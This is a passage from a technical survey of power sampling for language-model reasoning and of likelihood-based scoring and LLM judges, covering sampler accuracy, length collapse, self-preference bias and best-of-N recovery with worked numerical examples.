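Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with an estimate of the look-ahead factor, based on eight candidate continuations and eight sampled completions of each. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 and raised accuracy slightly, to 75.8%. Among the simpler methods they tested, choosing the most likely of 32 samples solved 68.4% of the problems, slightly fewer than taking one sample at temperature 0.25. A majority vote over 16 samples solved 78.9%, more than their sampler did. Their sampler beat the vote in the other eight combinations of model and benchmark,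 though in one case by only 0.2 points.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that these methods raise accuracy but argue that they do so by searching for likely texts, not by sampling from the power distribution. With any realistic amount of compute, they argue, the samplers stay far from that distribution.

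One argument about Karan and Du's sampler is that the first ratio in the acceptance formula outweighs the second as α grows, so the sampler accepts nearly every rewrite with a higher likelihood and few others. In runs of 400 steps, the sampler got stuck more often at higher α. This argument needs qualifying when the rewrites come from the model at temperature 1/α, as in Karan and Du's reasoning tests, because each token's probability then appears in both ratios with the same exponent and cancels. The sampler can still get stuck in that case, but it compares how concentrated the model's predictions were along the two endings, which is closer to self-certainty than to likelihood.

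Ji and colleagues' estimate has a different weakness. It raises the likelihoods of sampled completions to the power α − 1, which is 3, and averages the results. If two completions have log-likelihoods of −80 and −90, the first counts about 10¹³ times as much as the second. The likeliest completion therefore dominates each average, and the method picks whichever candidate happened to get the likeliest completion overall.

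A third sampler, Power-SMC, writes many candidates in parallel. It weights each by how much more probable it is under the power distribution than under the procedure that wrote it, and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 candidates and α = 4. Within 64 tokens, only about eight candidates still had a meaningful share of the weight, and by the end the 64 candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. On the one question for which they plotted likelihoods, the outputs were about as likely at α = 4 as at α = 1.5, whereas samples from the power distribution itself would have become more likely as α rose.

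If the samplers are only searching for likely texts, a simple search should work equally well. Talwar and colleagues built a search that runs 16 samples at temperature 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four with the highest log-likelihood. They compared it with likelihood best-of-N and with Power-RLOO, a model they trained towards the power distribution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

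| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-N, highest sum | 62.6 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, highest mean | 67.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Search with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
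| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 |

On MATH500, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points more than low temperature with the base model. The search with copying achieved 6.9 points of that gain and choosing by the mean achieved 4.1, while choosing by the sum scored half a point less than low temperature. These results support the critics. On GPQA, however, the search did worse than low temperature for all three models, so it is not a full substitute for Power-SMC. A difference of a point or less on GPQA is one or two questions.

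Better sampling may still help. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, changes only where the sampler cuts the text before rewriting it. If the first 20 tokens of a 600-token solution determine the proof strategy, a random cut falls among them only about 3% of the time, so the sampler rarely tries a different strategy. The new sampler cuts more often where the model's uncertainty has just risen sharply. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised MATH500 accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%.

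They also compared their sampler with best-of-N, which chose the sample with the highest average log-likelihood and was given at least as many tokens as their sampler used. Their sampler beat best-of-N in all six comparisons at ordinary temperature and in five of the six at low temperature. This shows that a power sampler's advantage over best-of-N can come from more than extra tokens. It may still come from better search rather than from the power distribution itself, because their sampler also found likelier texts than Karan and Du's did.

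### Training towards the target

Power-RLOO tests the target more directly. Talwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the starting model's log-likelihood as the reward. They sampled the model at temperature 1/α throughout, so training only had to supply the look-ahead factor, and raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

On Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the trained model scored highest on both benchmarks, beating low temperature by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on GPQA. On Phi, it did no better than best-of-N on MATH500 and scored 3 points below Power-SMC. On GPQA, it scored slightly higher than both, but no better than low temperature. Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the power distribution closely helps only when the model already suits the task. Two models are little evidence for that rule, and how closely Power-RLOO matches the distribution is uncertain. The training loss falls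 as the model approaches the target, but we can't tell from the loss how far away the model still is, because the sum over all texts is unknown.

Training collapsed on the base model, which wrote extremely short outputs, so there was no accuracy worth reporting. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose a model nearly always writes 200 tokens, with the equivalent of 1.2 equally likely choices at each one. Once in a million times, it gives one particular short reply instead. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ long texts, each with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The fourth powers of their probabilities add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, while the fourth power of the short reply's probability is 10⁻²⁴. The power distribution would therefore return the short reply practically every time.

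This is the same problem as the empty translation, but more severe, because here even random sampling returns the degenerate text. Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid it because their samples never come close to following the distribution. Talwar and colleagues think the Instruct model avoided it because tuning on chats had taught it how long a reply should be.

In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse with two other ways of training towards the power distribution. When they used the average log-probability per token instead, accuracy improved at first but later fell as the model learned to repeat meaningless tokens. The biases of sums and averages can therefore also make training fail. To offset the effect of length, they learn a constant bonus or penalty per token for each prompt. They acknowledge that this can change how texts of different lengths rank against each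 other, so the model no longer aims at the exact power distribution. They report that their method matches or beats GRPO on reasoning tasks.

A model can also learn from a sampler's output. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used Power-SMC to generate 16 candidates per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the model on them, giving more weight to those more probable under the power distribution. On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained model solved 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. The trained model solved 78.4% with one answer, achieving 94% of the sampler's gain with a fraction of the computation per answer.

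Potraghloo and colleagues also had to correct for length. They lower a finished candidate's weight at the average rate at which the unfinished candidates' weights fall, so that a candidate gains no advantage by stopping early. This correction too moves the training away from the exact power distribution.

The gain varies with the model. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 added 19.9 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training raised the Llama model's score by 3.3 points when it included an extra term that kept the model's token predictions close to the original's at that temperature, and lowered it by 4.8 points without that term. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually easy to improve, since other researchers have raised its scores with rewards unrelated to correctness.

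### One exponent for every question

Karan and Du found α = 4 best on average, and Ji and colleagues found 4 or 5 best and 8 too strong. The best value for a single question can be quite different. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove a simple rule for how accuracy changes with α:

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

*P* is the probability of a correct answer under the power distribution, and δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct answers to a question minus that of the incorrect ones. When *P* = 0.5, raising α by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to *P* if δ = 1 and subtracts about the same amount if δ = −1. Sharpening therefore helps only on questions where the correct answers are more likely than the incorrect ones, and a correlation between likelihood and correctness pooled over many questions doesn't guarantee that for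 each question.

Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 MATH500 questions, with 16 samples each. One question did best at α = 16, while another already had a perfect score at α = 2. On average, α = 4 scored 17 percentage points lower than the best α for each question, though picking the best of five noisy results exaggerates this gap.

Their method raises α when the answers that agree with most other samples are also more likely, and lowers it when they are less likely. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.4%, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. But it ends with a majority vote, so the fairer comparison is with plain majority voting, which scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' tests.

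Power sampling can also make voting less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that moving from a vote over eight ordinary samples to the power distribution with α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 0.15 each, one wrong solution has 0.25, and the rest is spread over rare texts. The correct answer leads by 0.45 to 0.25. After sharpening with α = 4, the wrong answer has about 72% of the probability and wins the vote.

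The strength of the effect also differs between questions, because α multiplies gaps in log-likelihood. With α = 4, if one solution's log-likelihood is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of 20. If the gap is 10, the factor is 10¹³. Yang and colleagues therefore weight solutions by their rank within a question instead of by likelihood, and limit how much weight the top ranks can gain.

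### Text without a right answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. A likely solution to a mathematics problem may follow a standard method without mistakes, and it doesn't matter if it is dull, but a likely story may be one that readers have seen before. Selective sampling, an earlier method that sharpened the distribution over whole texts, did worse with human raters than simple token-by-token methods, although unlike power sampling, it discarded the most probable texts.

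The AlpacaEval results are the main evidence on tasks without checkable answers. Power sampling scored higher than low-temperature sampling for both Qwen models and lower for Phi. A language model judged the responses, and the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were so low that its gain corresponds to about six of the 805 prompts. Many of the prompts are requests for information, so the results are weak evidence about creative writing.

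For creative writing, people have preferred sampling that makes likely text less common. *XTC* (2026) tests a token-level method that sometimes excludes the most probable next tokens. Crowdworkers compared its output with ordinary output from Gemma 3 27B on 100 writing prompts, with three people judging each pair. They found the method's output more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and rated its quality significantly higher. For creative writing with preference-tuned models, Chen and colleagues propose an exponent below 1, which makes unlikely texts more common, and report gains in variety and quality. Both results make it doubtful that the gains from power sampling in mathematics would carry over to stories, though neither is a test of power sampling with α above 1.

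No published study appears to include human comparisons of power-sampled text with ordinary samples. A useful study would also include low-temperature sampling and best-of-N selection by average log-likelihood, since these account for much of the gain in mathematics. It would compare outputs of similar length.

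## Scoring and judging text with probabilities

Power sampling and likelihood best-of-N apply a model's probabilities to its own outputs. The same probabilities can score text from any source, for example to compare two translation systems or to grade a human-written summary.

### From likelihood metrics to judges

BARTScore (2021) gives the BART model one text *x* as input and computes the length-normalised log-likelihood of another text *y*. The score measures different things depending on the two texts. If *x* is an article and *y* its summary, a high score suggests that the summary follows from the article. If *x* is the summary and *y* a human reference, the score falls when the summary leaves out something in the reference. GPTScore (2023) applies the same idea to larger models such as GPT-3 and adds a written instruction, for example to write a fluent summary, so that one model can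 score several qualities.

Such metrics need no human ratings and can score a paraphrase well where counting matching words would miss it. They also have the usual weaknesses of likelihood. For example, a metric built on the German–English translation model would score the literal "with announcement" far above the better "predictably".

Developers now mostly ask a language model for a verdict instead, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three common formats. The judge can pick the better of two texts, rate one text on a scale, or mark each criterion in a list as met or unmet. Some judges, such as G-Eval, are general models with written instructions, while others, such as Prometheus and JudgeLM, were trained specifically for judging.

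Probabilities can still enter the verdict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges explain their view of two responses and then write a letter. They computed the score of response A from the probabilities of the two letters:

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so the researchers had each pair scored in both orders and averaged each response's two scores. If a response gets 0.78 when it comes first and 0.56 when it comes second, its final score is 0.67.

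When a judge rates texts, a developer can multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. Suppose the judge gives one text a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another text 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores. The most probable rating is 4 for both texts, but the weighted averages are 4.2 and 3.8.

These are probabilities of the verdict, not of the text being judged. A judge could in principle rate a very improbable text highly, but in practice the probability it assigns to a text may affect the rating.

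### Judges and familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared the replies of two chatbots. They had eight of these chatbots judge pairs that included one of their own replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight, three of which slightly underrated their own replies.

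To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often judges and people chose each reply. Most judges favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and four of the six the researchers could test did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges chose their own replies about as often as others' replies. Since a model's own text usually has low perplexity to that model, the researchers concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text.

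They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available. They found the same pattern in several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did.

But a judge can react more strongly to low perplexity than people do without being biased. Suppose the reply with lower perplexity really is better in 70% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it 70% of the time. People who voted at random in 30% of cases and correctly in the rest would choose it only 64% of the time. The perfect judge would seem to overvalue low perplexity because the human votes contain more noise. This probably explains little about the weaker judges, such as Vicuna, but it could matter for better ones.

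*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) measures the bias. For each text, they put the human and judge ratings on the same scale and subtracted the human rating from the judge's. Their bias score is the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood. A positive score means the judge overrates likely texts and underrates unlikely ones.

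They then used the judge's worst mistakes to correct it:

1. Rescale the log-likelihoods and the rating differences so that each averages 0 and has a range from −1 to 1.
2. Add the two numbers for each training text and ignore the sign of the result.
3. Take the eight texts with the highest totals and put them in the judge's prompt as examples, with the human ratings.

A likely text (0.8) that the judge overrated (0.7) gets a total of 1.5, while an equally likely text that the judge underrated (−0.7) gets 0.1. The prompt therefore shows the judge likely texts that it overrated and unlikely texts that it underrated. The "before" figures come from a prompt with eight random examples.

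| Task and judge | Bias before | Bias after | Correlation with human ratings before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences describing data, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Sentences describing data, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Every change is an improvement, but among these overall figures only GPT-3.5's rise from 0.48 to 0.58 is statistically significant at the 5% level. When GPT-3.5 judged the sentences describing data, its bias was 0.43 for relevance and 0.26 for fluency. The difference makes sense, since a likely sentence is often fluent but may have little to do with the data.

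The method has two weak points. Ohi and colleagues had no likelihoods from GPT-3.5, so they substituted Llama 2's. They also used summed log-likelihood, which tends to fall as sentences get longer, so a judge that unfairly marked down long sentences would appear to have a likelihood bias.

### Whether familiarity explains self-preference

Familiarity plays a smaller role in later studies. Pombal and colleagues gave judges programs that had failed an automatic test and counted how often the judges marked them as passing. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed programs and about 2% of those from unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of the gap arises because strong models make subtler mistakes. But when the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

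A repeat of the comparison for nine open models used only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity to each judge. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 within this group. It was 0.94 for following instructions and 1.03 for medical advice, but 1.48 for programs. This doesn't fully rule out familiarity, because a judge's own programs may still be more familiar to it than others in the same quarter. The difference was clearer between programs a judge recognised as its own, where the ratio was 1.88, and those it didn't, where it was 0.72.

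*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers hid who wrote each text and accounted for its quality and for how strict each judge was. Telling judges that a text was their own or another model's changed their scores. Perplexity can't explain that change, because the text was identical.

Judges can also have biases that perplexity only partly accounts for. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. At equal perplexity, the judge still tended to prefer an English answer to a Chinese one.

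Self-preference varies between judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other model's. It also cites evidence that when questions have checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. The preference for likely text therefore seems real in several models, but it does not explain self-preference in general.

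### People also like familiar text

If people share this preference, likelihood should predict their choices to some extent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the human tendency typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to believe what is easy to read. Their model splits the reward *r* that people give a response into its real usefulness and a bonus for being likely under a base model:

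$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response with the higher average log-likelihood per token was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

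A response whose average log-likelihood was one standard deviation higher than the other response's had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. If the odds were otherwise even, it would be rated higher about 59% of the time. One standard deviation is a large difference, about 0.6 per token. In the earlier illustration with 50 solutions of 200 tokens, the most likely solution averaged −0.36 per token and a typical one −0.50. At α = 0.57, this difference of 0.14 would give the most likely solution only a 52% chance of being rated higher.

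Equally correct responses can also differ in other ways. A well-organised response may be both easier to predict and more helpful. A longer response may have a higher average because later tokens are usually easier to predict, and people may rate it higher because it contains more detail. The estimate of α therefore probably reflects some real differences in quality as well as any bias.

The researchers also tested five base models on four other sets of preferences. The preferred response was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 labeled one set, and another mixed several kinds of label. In the two sets with human labels, the range was 51.6% to 56.4% for Reddit summaries and 56.2% to 60.8% for assistant replies. People's taste for typical text should therefore make likelihood slightly better than chance at predicting preferences, but the effect is much too weak to make likelihood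 a good guide. It also applies to responses that are already readable, so we can infer little from it about the repetitive texts with the highest likelihoods.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias makes preference-tuned models repetitive. Putting their reward into the formula for an ideally tuned model gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful responses, tuning would make each response's probability proportional to a power of its original probability. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, which would concentrate nearly all the probability on the most typical responses.

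But they estimated α from per-token averages, while this formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole text. For a 200-token response, the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and the exponent is only 1.03. For a 10-token joke, the exponent would be 1.57. If people react to the per-token average in the same way at every length, typicality bias could noticeably reduce the variety of short jokes but would have much less effect on long essays.

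### Good scores overall, poor choices within a prompt

A judge's score, like the pooled likelihoods of correct and incorrect solutions, can separate good responses from bad ones across many prompts but help little in choosing among responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this problem for judges that write a score instead of reporting a likelihood.

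Here is an invented case with two prompts and three responses to each, with quality and the judge's score both out of 100:

| Prompt | Response | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | 2 | 85 | 85 |
| Easy | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Hard | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Hard | 2 | 35 | 35 |
| Hard | 3 | 30 | 40 |

The correlation between quality and score across all six responses is 0.95, because the responses to the easy prompt are better and the judge gives them higher scores. But for each prompt, the judge gives the worst response the highest score, so choosing the top-scoring response is worse than choosing at random.

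Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Each response also had a reference score, which Landesberg treats as its quality but acknowledges is only a proxy.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

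$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best response} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Each term is an average over prompts. Random choice scores 0% and a perfect judge 100%. In the invented case, recovery is −100%.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, which many developers would consider acceptable, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

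Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Under simple assumptions, recovery equals this correlation within prompts. Suppose quality and scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and there are no ties. The highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and so is the highest of four quality values. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, a response's expected quality is ρ times its score, so picking the highest score gains 1.03ρ out of a possible 1.03. More samples raise both gains by the same factor, so the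 share recovered stays at ρ.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the gain from choosing by likelihood. A score that has a correlation of ρ with quality agrees with it on ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. Log-probability agreed with labellers on 54.3% of the larger supervised model's summary pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.13. Choosing the most probable summary would then achieve about 13% of the possible gain, or somewhat more if the labellers' choices were noisy.

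GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, below the 27% that the simple case predicts. Landesberg attributes this partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

Easy comparisons can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar responses. Five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts varied widely:

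| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the other judges, so the 21.0% is not a limit on what judges can do, and newer models may do better still. But every judge's correlation was lower within prompts.

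The main test used responses from different models or instructions, while best-of-N usually draws all its samples from one model. A small trial closer to best-of-N used four samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's over all responses, but recovery was 2.2%. This recovery figure is a very rough estimate because the trial had so few prompts.

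### Breaking ties and correcting scores

When GPT-5 compared two responses directly instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time when it named a winner. The judge could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

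Comparisons lost their advantage in a small test where the judge compared every pair of four responses. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, it was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. A probability-weighted average score might also break ties without extra comparisons, but Landesberg did not test one.

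Correcting the scores helped much less. A fitted curve that never reverses the order of scores raised the overall correlation by an average of about 23% across the five judges. It hardly changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points), as expected. Adding response length to the correction raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke ties, but it made the judges' ordering of pairs less accurate.

### How well a judge knows its own reliability

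Landesberg also tested how well GPT-5's confidence in a comparison matched its results, using 490 pairs. One measure was the probability of the token "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The other was elicited probability, the number GPT-5 gave when asked how likely A was to be better. The table groups the pairs by each measure and shows how often the reference scores favoured A.

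| Probability that A is better | Elicited: average | A was better | Token: average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for elicited probabilities. These averages count each group equally, whereas the usual expected calibration error weights groups by the number of pairs. Most token probabilities were in the top or bottom group, where the gaps were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably increase their average gap.

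Landesberg explains that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format. A model that has to write only "A" or "B" gives one letter a very high probability, even when that letter is wrong. Asking for a probability makes the model evaluate how uncertain the comparison is. The study doesn't test this explanation separately. In a related test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%, so more deliberation alone may not explain the improvement.

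Much of the difference is also easy to correct. Applying a temperature of 6 to the average token probability in each group turns 0.98 into 0.66 and 0.03 into 0.36, and reduces the average gap from 0.27 to about 0.10. This overstates how well the correction works, because the temperature was chosen to fit the same pairs, but it shows that much of the original gap comes from a poor scale.

The elicited probabilities may still contain more information. A was better in 12% of pairs in the group with the lowest elicited probabilities and 76% in the group with the highest. For token probabilities, the figures were 31% and 61%. This suggests that the elicited probabilities have better discrimination as well as better calibration. In Kumaran's tests of models' own multiple-choice answers, however, stated confidence added almost no information about correctness beyond what token probabilities provided.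 Comparing two texts by other models is a different task, and 490 pairs judged by one model aren't enough to show which measure is generally better.

As with weighted votes, poor calibration can change which response a developer chooses when they compare responses in pairs and add up each one's chances of winning. Suppose response A has a 0.98 chance against B and 0.40 against both C and D, for a total of 1.78. C has 0.60 against A, 0.55 against B and 0.50 against D, for a total of 1.65, so A comes first because of its extreme probability against B. If that 0.98 should be 0.61, as in the table, A's total falls to 1.41 and C comes first.
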